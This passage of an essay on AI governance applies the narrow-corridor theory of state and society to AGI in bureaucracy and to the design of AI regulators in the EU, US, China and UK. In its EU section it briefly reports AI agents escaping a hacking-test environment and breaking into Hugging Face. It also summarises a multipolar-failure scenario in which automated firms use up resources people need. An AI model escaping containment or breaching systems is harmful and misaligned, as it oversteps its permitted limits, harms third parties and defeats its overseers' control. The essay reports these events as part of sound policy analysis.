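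Zambia is the only country the models placed outside its expected region. Songhori had labelled it a Paper Leviathan, but the models put it in the corridor by 2020, scoring about 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state, because of its multiparty politics since 1991 and its peaceful transfers of power. Songhori finds this placement defensible. However, Robinson's warning about Congo and Sierra Leone applies, since elections do not show that a government can enforce its laws, and the models may have counted elections toward the state's score.

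The other Paper Leviathans fit poorly too. Colombia ended at 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, at the lower edge of the corridor. Lebanon ended at 4.8 and 1.9, the profile of an Absent Leviathan, and the Cato Institute's reviewer classes it as one. Songhori separates the two types by whether a country has the legal forms of a state, not by its position. The Congo was the only country to end weak on both axes, at about 3.2 on each, where Acemoglu and Robinson's description would put a Paper Leviathan, but Songhori had labelled it Absent. The Paper Leviathan therefore has no clear place on this map, and the formal model has no resting point for it either.

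The paths offer a little evidence on Fukuyama's question. India began in 1885 with a strong colonial state, and its society gradually caught up. France began in 1789 with society ahead. Both ended in the corridor, so on these scores neither order is necessary. But the paths don't show that state and society made each other stronger. Edward Glaeser and co-authors, whom Ozturk cites among the critics of the institutional work, argue that education and earlier development may improve institutions. Rising education could raise both scores at once without any race between state and society.

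### The Economist dispute

The Economist's article of 17 August 2026 asked whether Acemoglu's scholarship justifies his position at the top of his profession. It does not mention *The Narrow Corridor*, and most of its evidence concerns his other work. Its main target is the 2001 paper with Simon Johnson and Robinson on which his Nobel prize largely rests. They argued that European colonisers built extractive institutions where settlers died in large numbers and inclusive ones where settlers survived, and that this difference still affects countries' wealth. David Albouy found in 2012 that the paper had assigned some countries death rates from other countries, and that the estimates became unreliable once he corrected for this and other adjustments. Acemoglu told The Economist that Albouy got his result by leaving out half the data. He added that he would change some details of the estimation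 today, but not the mortality figures.

*A briga entre Acemoglu, o Nobel de economia de 2024*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that Acemoglu complained on X the next evening and asked for a right of reply. The Economist published his letter online on 21 August. Habertürk's *Nobel ödüllü Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'teki eleştirilere yanıt* summarises his complaints. He thought it absurd to base a verdict on one blogger and unnamed economists talking over drinks. The magazine used a caution about a recent paper on birth rates against him, though he and his co-authors had already published that caution themselves. He also accused it of picking superficially from constructive criticism by Cowen and Fukuyama, and of promoting AI at the expense of his new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, only half a chapter of which deals with AI and democracy.

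The blogger was Noah Smith, who wrote that the magazine had taken his words from a tweet without contacting him. He considers many of the criticisms justified and calls the empirical foundations of *Why Nations Fail* fairly shaky, but he denies that the criticisms discredit Acemoglu. He says one could find questionable assumptions and weak results in any top economist's work. Programmable Mutter's *The Acemoglu Wars Are All About AI* (2026) treats the attack as part of a larger fight over whether anyone should steer or slow AI.

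The dispute over settler deaths matters less to the corridor theory than the amount of debate suggests, because none of the book's cases depends on those figures. But critics could recalculate a number in the 2001 paper, and they found problems with it. The corridor theory has not yet produced a comparable number to check, so the lack of a similar refutation is only weak evidence for it.

In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.53 per cent to productivity over ten years. He now accepts the criticism that he left out new uses of the technology, and he told The Economist that he had not foreseen "agentic AI", systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone can accept his account of state and society without accepting his forecasts about AI.

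### What an argument about AI can borrow

The safest ideas to borrow are the discouragement effect and the point that a tool that makes control easier can widen the gap between state and society before the public responds. Laboratory contests support the first, and Hariri and Wingender's history of weapons supports the second. The parallel between machine guns and surveillance models is imperfect, but it gives a reason to build public safeguards while a government is acquiring AI tools, not years afterwards.

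People writing about AI governance can also follow the theory in considering the power of the state and of society together, provided that they name the people involved. Anyone proposing that an agency inspect frontier developers should specify who can read the inspection reports, who can overrule the agency and what happens if it ignores them. "Society" is too vague, since it could mean a union, a newspaper or the developer.

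The diagram can't reliably be used as a map, because nobody can say how far the United States is from the corridor's edge or how far a new AI law would move it. None of this evidence shows that a stronger regulator will lead to a stronger public to watch it, as the Red Queen effect predicts. Anyone relying on that effect should explain who will fund the public's oversight. The Independent Institute's complaint about fair comparisons applies here too. An argument for a new AI regulator should compare the agency a country is likely to get, given its budget, staff and politicians, with the alternatives it could actually have.

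## What do AI governance writers claim when they invoke the corridor?

Bullock and colleagues give one of the most detailed accounts of what AI could do to a country in the corridor. They think AGI could push the country towards the Despotic Leviathan if the state gains more from it than private groups do, or towards the Absent Leviathan if private groups gain more. They do not predict which will happen.

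These writers see liberal democracy as a balance that technology has upset before. They cite the argument that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against elites. Democratic governments adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining. In the formal model's terms, factories made it easier for society to build strength. AGI could do the same for society or for the state.

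Bullock and colleagues follow these effects through decisions inside agencies, the structure of agencies and democratic input. By AGI they mostly mean a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks, but sometimes one that could replace human labour on essentially all tasks. Many of the gains they expect follow from the stronger definition, since if AGI does nearly everything better and more cheaply than an official, good government would automate nearly everything. They base the dangers more on experience with existing systems.

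### Decisions inside agencies

The US government's 2023 inventory of its own AI listed over 1,000 uses. Most produce data, simplify it or help an official decide. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make an "artificial bureaucrat" the default for most government tasks. Earlier research by members of the group recommends letting software decide alone only where cases are clear, repeatable and fairly simple, but Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to remove that limit.

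Their example is a policy analyst who gathers evidence and interprets legislation. In the automated version, one AI agent reviews licensing rules, a second checks case law, and a third contacts outsiders for data. The system merges their results, and a human administrator approves or rejects the recommendation. The administrator is a weaker safeguard than she appears because she may never see evidence the agents left out.

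Bullock and colleagues also think AGI could make government fairer. The US tax authority audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, and this falls heavily on Black single mothers. They trace the problem partly to software that opens these audits automatically because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and work through the complicated returns of rich taxpayers. The gain is plausible, but officials would have to choose to use the system to audit the rich. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that rich taxpayers could also use AGI to make their finances harder to follow.

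Bullock and colleagues have several worries about this kind of automation. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain how a large model arrives at its output. An organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it does for its staff, but nobody can punish an AI system in the way that deters a person. Many agencies might also run on the same underlying model, so one flaw could harm people in all of them while oversight remains local. Bullock and colleagues are also unsure that AI agents can reproduce human officials' loyalty to the public interest.

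### The structure of agencies

In a traditional agency, a caseworker or police officer meets the citizen and uses some judgement. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a "system-level" bureaucracy, in which centralised systems make routine decisions and few or no such officials remain. A speed camera that sends fines automatically is an example. Bullock and colleagues draw on research suggesting that AI may speed up the shift to this kind of bureaucracy, even in organisations that once resisted it.

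AGI could extend the system-level form to work that now requires judgement. Bullock and colleagues imagine one agency that is a single vast system, copying itself to handle many tasks at once and sharing information internally. Another keeps the offices and hierarchy described by the sociologist Max Weber, with an AI agent in each post. They expect both to be faster and more predictable than human officials, who can weigh only a few options in the time they have, and to have fewer principal-agent problems, in which the people who carry out an instruction pursue some other aim.

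This last benefit is hard to separate from their greatest concern about agencies, the centralisation of control. An agency that carries out a legislature's instructions without distortion would do the same for a president who wanted to punish opponents. Bullock and colleagues warn that unless governments deliberately spread control over AGI, very few people will make the decisions, which they call incompatible with the institutions of a free society. They do not discuss how much friction inside government a free society might want to keep.

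Some existing systems show how hard automated agencies are to correct. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe a British system for detecting benefit fraud that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest a decision because front-line staff relied on the same opaque outputs. After public criticism, the benefits department paused only parts of the system. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams were cancelled during the pandemic, and it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. The government abandoned it entirely after a public outcry. The students probably had more success partly because they received their grades together and could compare them, while each benefit claimant dealt with the department alone.

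Failures may also become harder to see as administration improves. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) links stronger digital administration to fewer publicly known AI failures, although the known failures are no smaller. Capable agencies may make fewer mistakes, or they may keep more of them from becoming public. The study presents the second explanation as plausible but does not claim to have ruled out the first. If the second is right, greater state capacity can weaken society, because people have to know about a failure before they can organise against it.

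### Democratic input

Bullock and colleagues also expect AGI to change how citizens tell the government what to do. They discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express their preferences or even vote for them. Existing attempts are crude. One study they cite represents each person by a short list of demographic traits and stated preferences. Another found that language models voted fairly consistently in simulated elections when the ballot was simple and the counting method favoured proportional representation.

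With better twins, citizens could respond to far more government decisions than they have time to study. AGI could also draft and rank proposals, and elected representatives might end up overseeing that system instead of representing people. Bullock and colleagues worry that such a system might not do what people want or model them accurately, and that people might lose some dignity by handing over their part in politics.

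They suggest that a twin that represented its owner's interests in 99 per cent of cases would be a reasonable proxy. With 100 million voters, a 1 per cent error rate would mean a million wrong votes on every question. Errors in both directions might cancel out, but a bias shared by all the twins could decide a close vote.

Another problem is that societal power, in the corridor theory, depends on people acting together. A digital twin can report that its owner objects to a policy, but it cannot join a strike or refuse to pay a tax. If the government runs the twins, it can also find out which policies would cause unrest before the public hears of them. The state could then gain information while people lost the habit of organising.

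### Who would enforce the balance?

To keep countries in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing encrypted data without reading it, and research that makes AI decisions easier to explain. They want agencies to combine AGI with human administrators who can still exercise judgement. They also want policymakers to update the law on private uses of AGI, including competition law in case a few companies dominate the market. Governments would hold large-scale public deliberations and make artificial bureaucrats accountable to elected officials and the public. Before AGI arrives, officials and citizens would work through scenarios and test new institutions, starting with local trials.

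Almost all of this work falls to governments. The introduction promises recommendations for AI developers too, but the final section gives them little to do beyond working with social scientists and policymakers. The recommendations give nobody the specific job of finding out that an agency has stopped reviewing its AI's decisions, or the power to make it start again. The government would therefore be responsible for limiting the danger created by its own new strength. The recommendations also leave out the mobilised public, on which Acemoglu and Robinson's theory mainly relies.

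*Liberty by Design*, which also warns about an executive branch strengthened by AI, is more specific about enforcement. It argues that new laws will not be enough and that legislatures and courts should use AI to expand their own oversight, with humans in charge. This answers part of the question, since a legislative committee with its own AI could examine far more of an agency's decisions than its staff can now. But legislatures and courts are also parts of the state, so the question Acemoglu and Robinson ask about Enkidu, who was supposed to restrain the king, applies to them too.

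The weakness in the recommendations may come partly from how Bullock and colleagues describe the balance. In their abstract and final section, they weigh state capacity against individual liberty, but when they explain the theory, they weigh it against societal power, as Acemoglu and Robinson do. In the original theory, liberty results when state and society are both strong. If liberty is instead weighed against state capacity, any gain in state capacity looks like a threat to liberty, and there is no reason to expect the two to grow together. This framing also leaves out the cage of norms, in which people lose their liberty to their neighbours while the state does nothing.

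This affects the advice on privacy. Encryption adds to societal power when a union or a protest movement uses it to organise, but it can also protect a person's messages without giving them any influence over the agency that wants to read them. Bullock and colleagues mainly recommend privacy technology as protection for individuals, so they don't consider who would build or fund it for organisers.

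They also leave out the Paper Leviathan, although their example of the tax department that identified fraudulent firms and then failed to follow up comes close to one. A government that bought AGI for every ministry could still fail to act on what it found. The omission is partly understandable, since Songhori's map puts Paper and Absent Leviathans in the same region of weak states. But a country without rules for AI needs to write some, while a country that cannot enforce its rules needs staff and procedures.

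The omission also makes their Absent Leviathan too broad. They include individuals, civil society groups and malicious actors among those who might use AGI to outgrow the state. If criminals gain this power, ordinary citizens are no better organised than before, so the country could have both a weak state and a weak society, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a Paper Leviathan.

### A corridor squeezed from both sides

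The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote *數位 Plurality* (2024) with a community of contributors. *A Widening Gulf*, its chapter on the conflict between technology and democracy, argues that information technology narrows the corridor itself, whereas Bullock and colleagues describe a force that pushes a country towards one edge or the other.

The difference matters for policy because a country that AI has pushed towards despotism could try to return by limiting the state's use of it. If the corridor has narrowed, limiting the state may only move the country towards the other edge. The formal model suggests strengthening both state and society, since in the earlier worked example, a country where the two were evenly matched stayed in the corridor under cheaper monitoring only if both were already fairly strong.

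Weyl and Tang call one group of threats "anti-social". It includes social media that may increase isolation and polarisation, flexible work without union protection, and cryptocurrencies that help people evade taxes and regulation. They call the other group "centralizing". AI lets governments and companies watch people more closely, and small groups of engineers set rules that affect billions. Larger pools of data and capital improve AI models, so countries are under pressure to let data and capital concentrate to stay competitive.

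These groups do not match the two edges of the corridor. Tax evasion weakens the state, but isolation and insecure work mainly make people less able to organise. On Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram, that moves a country towards despotism, as mass surveillance does. Some of the "anti-social" threats therefore add to the centralising ones, and a government that responded to them only by strengthening itself could make matters worse. Relatedly, the chapter notes that authoritarian governments use the chaos of social media to divide democracies.

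The writers acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. They accept broad complaints about technology even where the evidence is imperfect, because they want to reconcile technologists with defenders of democracy. They also say that academics debate the role of social media in polarisation. The chapter is better read as a list of ways technology might affect state and society than as proof that the corridor has narrowed.

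It also argues that democratic governments have neglected their own technical capacity. The United Nations' 2022 e-government index ranked the United Arab Emirates 13th, Kazakhstan 28th and Saudi Arabia 31st, ahead of Canada at 32nd and Italy at 37th. These rankings seem to be only weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that states become most capable when society contests them, because the index covers only part of state capacity (online services, connectivity and human capital) and these are a few countries picked from a long list.

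### The 2021 forum exchange

The corridor came up in a discussion of AI risk several years before either of these works. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post published on 31 March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked how multiple AI systems could together cause a disaster. In one of its scenarios, companies hand more and more decisions to automated managers because slower companies lose business. Each board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop alone without losing business. The companies eventually trade mostly with one another and use up resources that people need to live.

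A "robust agent-agnostic process", such as this competition, depends little on who takes part. tkgilbert, probably the Thomas Krendl Gilbert whom Critch thanks for input on the concept, explained in a comment that roles and the structure of the market matter more than particular firms. Another commenter suggested the narrow corridor as an example, arguing that governments want more power, that civil society undermines governments it cannot control, and that in successful countries the two grow stronger together.

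The Red Queen effect resembles Critch's competition in that it does not depend on the particular participants, such as which king or union is involved. But in the basic formal model, the Red Queen effect can lead to liberty or away from it, depending on a country's starting balance between state and society. Critch's competition leads to disaster unless the companies or their governments agree to stop it.

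Gilbert was doubtful for another reason. He thought market failure was the most likely path to disaster and might require new antitrust action against AI companies. He also rejected the idea that Enlightenment values lead to a steady state in which liberty is guaranteed, but so do Acemoglu and Robinson. His point about markets is a stronger objection, because their theory has no separate place for companies. The other commenter agreed that the book's biggest open question was the relationship between state, society and markets, and suspected that societal power meant the influence of civil society in general and not only individual liberty. Bullock and colleagues' abstract later blurred that distinction.

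### The mechanism and the phrase

Several of these works would reach the same conclusions without the Red Queen effect. Bullock and colleagues describe state and society evolving together and contesting each other, but their recommendations need only the idea that a government can be too strong or too weak. Weyl and Tang borrow the image of a corridor and add their own account of what is narrowing it. The forum commenter uses the Red Queen effect itself, in a few lines and without developing it. Songhori's 2026 study measures countries against the theory, but it uses AI only to do the measuring, and the corridor's edges on its map are illustrative.

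*The Digital Gorilla* cites Acemoglu and Robinson's 2012 book, *Why Nations Fail*, only in passing and builds its argument on the separation of powers and federalism. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe people, the state and enterprises as three powers that check one another, whereas the corridor theory gives companies no separate place. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth power. They count a system as an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily override it.

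It also raises a question that the two-axis diagram leaves open, which is whether an AI system's power belongs to the agency using it. If the agency can overrule the system, that power adds to state capacity. If staff can no longer do the work without the system, as with the front-line staff in the British benefits case, the state may look stronger on the diagram while its officials have less control over what the state does.

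## What would a despotic, paper, absent or shackled AI regulator look like?

A regulator can look strong on an organisation chart while its officials control very little. Three questions help place one in Acemoglu and Robinson's typology: what can it do, who can stop it, and has it ever used its powers?

On the state's side, preventing an AI catastrophe would require a regulator with compulsory access to models and records, skilled staff, and the power to fine a company or halt a model.

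Society needs ways to find out what the regulator is doing and to change it. Courts can overturn its decisions, and legislatures can question its head or cut its budget. Published findings, independent auditors, whistleblowers and the press show the public what it is doing. Companies will usually sue a regulator that goes too far, but someone also has to be able to push a regulator that does nothing.

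Paper and Absent Leviathans are both weak, but only the Paper one has laws it could enforce, so asking whether a regulator uses its powers helps tell them apart. If the powers go unused, the regulator may be weak, or companies may be obeying to avoid a fine. Deterrence is the better explanation if the regulator has acted against a company that had good reason to refuse its demands, and if it usually learns of failures before journalists do.

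A despotic AI regulator could enter any laboratory and stop any model, and nobody outside the government could read its reasons or appeal. It could withhold a model from the public and pass it to the security services. A paper regulator would have a statute and a complaints form, but a company that ignored its letters would face no penalty. If the regulator were absent, companies would follow norms they wrote themselves, which would also affect users and smaller rivals who had no say in them. A shackled regulator could do most of what a despotic one can, but it would have to give reasons, and outsiders could overrule it.

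| Body | Access to models and records | Power to fine or halt | Powers used by December 2026 | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Both, by law | Both | Information requests | Shackled, but only just |
| White House accord | By agreement | Neither | None to use | Absent |
| Illinois, California, New York | Mainly records | Fines | Investigations in several states | Between Absent and Shackled |
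| China's cyberspace regulator | Both, for public services | Both | Registration, removals, fines | Despotic |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Neither | None to use | Not a regulator |

### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model when a company's documents are not enough, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the test and request access to the model, including its source code.

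The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

These powers are strongest once a model is on the market, but the most alarming events of 2026 happened before release. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, though not testing under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act covers the incident, while a Commission official thinks it can apply when an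 escaped model affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the office is weakest when a company first learns what a new model can do.

Staffing also limits the AI Office. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the office had 145 people, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had earlier said that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety team therefore seems to have grown little, if at all, as the office's new powers approached.

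It also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports, citing Politico. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow hiring largely to EU pay scales, which cannot match salaries at AI companies.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates about 40 openings for contract agents during 2027, on one-year contracts extendable to six years in total. Both the posts and the openings depend on the 2027 budget. If all 38 posts went to the safety and compliance teams, the two teams would have 110 people between them. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

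The AI Office prefers persuasion to orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks fall short. The office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

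Some of the requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Under the article on fines, providers of general-purpose models can also be fined for failing to comply with a request.

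On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the reports the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her view that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The office therefore does poorly on the question of who hears about incidents first. A regulator with its own staff inside the companies might have heard sooner, though not about incidents the companies had missed.

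Outsiders have several ways to check the office. A company can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent scientists that supports the office. Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that a separate advisory forum met on 16 November and elected two co-chairs, one from a civil-liberties group and one from an AI company.

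These checks protect companies from too much enforcement better than they protect the public from too little. Someone worried about a frontier model can file a complaint but cannot easily make the Commission investigate. Citizens have more power under the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which began to apply on 2 December, because they can invoke it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

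The AI Office fits best near the bottom of the corridor, where it is narrowest, but the case for calling it a Paper Leviathan is strong. It had used only its mildest formal power, and an open letter that Uuk summarised in late November was still urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Political pressure could also keep the Commission from using the stronger powers. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

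The main reply is that four months is a short time. Companies answered the first requests, and the office asked more specific questions less than three months later. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027. If the Commission evaluates a model against a company's wishes, or imposes a fine that survives in court, the office will clearly be a shackled regulator. If a company refuses access and the Commission only opens another round of talks, it will be better described as a paper one.

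### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

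Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, at the start of February 2027.

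On 3 December the task force met the signatories, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by that date.

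A June order had already set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models. It lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that the government kept its rulebook for frontier models private (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

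As a regulator, the accord is an Absent Leviathan. No company has to show a model to anyone, and nobody can halt one. The companies jointly set the standards, hire the auditor and appoint the committee that reads the audit. Smaller developers and the public have no part in this.

The best objection is that the federal government is far from weak. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. If a company publicly promises an audit and never holds one, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive, which would give the accord some legal force. Dagens PS also reports that US export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities.

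But this strength is also a reason to worry about despotism. The FTC's chairman is a vice chair of the task force, under the country's intelligence chief. If a company lends the government its model because it fears an investigation, it has obeyed the state without any order that a court could review. The arrangement could therefore be absent for the public and close to despotic for a company that has fallen out of favour.

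Some checks remain. Private plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, so courts can at least examine the companies. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres.

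A statute with inspection powers and a published rulebook would move the United States towards the corridor. If the December deadline passes without an auditor and there are no consequences, the Absent label will be hard to dispute. Evidence that officials had used early access to favour one company over another would suggest despotism instead.

### Illinois, California and New York

States have passed AI safety laws while Congress is still debating. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who raise concerns and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar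 rules but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors.

These laws strengthen society more than they strengthen the state. They give employees, auditors, journalists and courts material they can use, while officials can get records and seek fines but gain little ability to test models themselves. A $1 million fine equals less than half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Neither the California nor the New York law provides a general power to halt a dangerous model.

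That puts the three states between the Absent and Shackled types, on the side where society outweighs the state. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a regulator can reasonably start there if the state's capacity then grows, but it can also stay there. The laws could fail if companies publish plans and officials file them, but nobody working for the government can tell whether the plans would work.

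The opposing argument starts with the attorneys general, who have broad powers to investigate companies under older consumer-protection laws. In 1998 most of them together won a settlement from the tobacco industry worth more than $200 billion over 25 years. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were already investigating the AI incidents. Either a court judgment that forced a frontier developer to change its practices or state agencies with their own model testers would justify the Shackled label. A federal law that overrode the states without replacing their rules would push the country further towards the Absent Leviathan.

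### China's cyberspace regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China is also a Communist Party office, and the same staff work under both names. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The regulator publishes a list of registered services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

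The Cyberspace Administration of China is a Despotic Leviathan. It has used its powers against a large company, ordering app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi in 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and fining it about 8 billion yuan in 2022. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the same party that runs the regulator. Journalists and independent groups cannot safely campaign against the regulator's decisions.

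Some evidence suggests that outsiders can influence the Chinese regulator. The draft of the 2023 rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and scholars commented, the final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, and it exempted AI that a company develops without offering it to the public. But commenting on a draft is a weak form of societal power, since the regulator decides which objections to accept. If a Chinese court cancelled one of the regulator's decisions and the regulator obeyed, the despotic label would need to change.

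The exemption also raises a doubt about the regulator's strength, because dangerous abilities would first appear in unreleased models, which these rules do not cover. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test for, most of them about what a model says, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Staff who are good at finding forbidden speech may not be able to tell whether a model could attack a power grid. On the risk of an AI catastrophe, the agency may therefore be closer to a Paper Leviathan, even though the state around it is despotic.

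### When the regulator and the state come apart

A weak agency in a despotic state poses a different danger from one in a country such as Colombia. The Chinese government could order its security ministries and state laboratories to supply the skills the agency lacked, and no court or newspaper could object to the powers they took. Citizens of such a state might be under surveillance and still unprotected from catastrophe, and a better-staffed regulator would fix only the lack of protection.

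The United States has the opposite combination, a capable state whose AI regulator barely exists. Officials who urgently needed to stop a model could turn to export controls, the FTC or the intelligence agencies. These have their own rules and overseers, but none was set up to judge whether an AI model is safe. Improvising in this way would also be harder to oversee, because the public would not know in advance which agency would act or under what law.

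The EU's AI Office has no national state behind it, and most of the companies it supervises are American, so it relies mainly on their wish to sell in Europe. It also shares enforcement with national authorities. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's press release, the office covers AI systems offered by the provider of the underlying model, while national authorities enforce the rules for most others. A country with an understaffed authority could have a Paper regulator for those other systems even if the office in Brussels became strong.

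The UK AI Security Institute has researchers who can test frontier models, but it has no legal powers over developers. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and in December 2024 it and its American counterpart published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release, so it depends on developers' consent. A developer could end its access after an embarrassing finding, which may make the institute careful about what it publishes. Legal powers would make it a regulator, and its accountability to society would then matter much more than it does now, because officials who can already understand the models would also be able to control them.

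## Will AI hollow out the administrative state or supercharge it?

The administrative state is the American term for the permanent agencies that do most of a government's daily work, including inspecting, taxing, licensing and paying benefits. An AI regulator would be one of them, and without one, other agencies would have to step in during an emergency. Some writers expect AI to leave these agencies too weak to do their work, while others expect it to let them watch and control far more than they can now. In 2023 Samuel Hammond, who later wrote about the corridor with Bullock, described both futures but thought weakness more likely in the United States.

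### Why Hammond expects agencies to shrink

In the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Hammond bases his argument on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist when they could buy every task from outsiders. Coase answered that finding outsiders, bargaining with them and checking their work all cost money, so a firm does a job itself when these costs are high. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. Factory owners and their neighbours could in principle bargain over smoke, but a pollution tax is cheaper to arrange. If AI makes bargaining and checking cheap, private contracts can replace some of what agencies do.

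Hammond's example is ride-hailing. Cities used to license taxis, which gave passengers some assurance of quality. Uber and Lyft matched riders directly with drivers and used ratings and tracking to police drivers' conduct. By his figures, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and control of the trade passed from a public commission to competing companies.

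But in 2018 New York City capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles, and its taxi commission set a minimum rate of pay for the drivers. The taxi trade lost most of its customers, but the commission survived, and it now regulates the ride-hailing companies using trip records that they must give it.

Cheaper monitoring could help governments elsewhere too, and Hammond cites evidence that it once did. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, when railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials.

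Hammond gives two reasons why liberal governments would still lose ground. Private companies adopt AI faster, and constitutional rights bind the state more tightly than companies. For example, the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination would constrain prosecutors even if they had a nearly perfect lie detector, while an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face for signs of lying. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because governments can buy data they aren't allowed to collect themselves, and US agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers.

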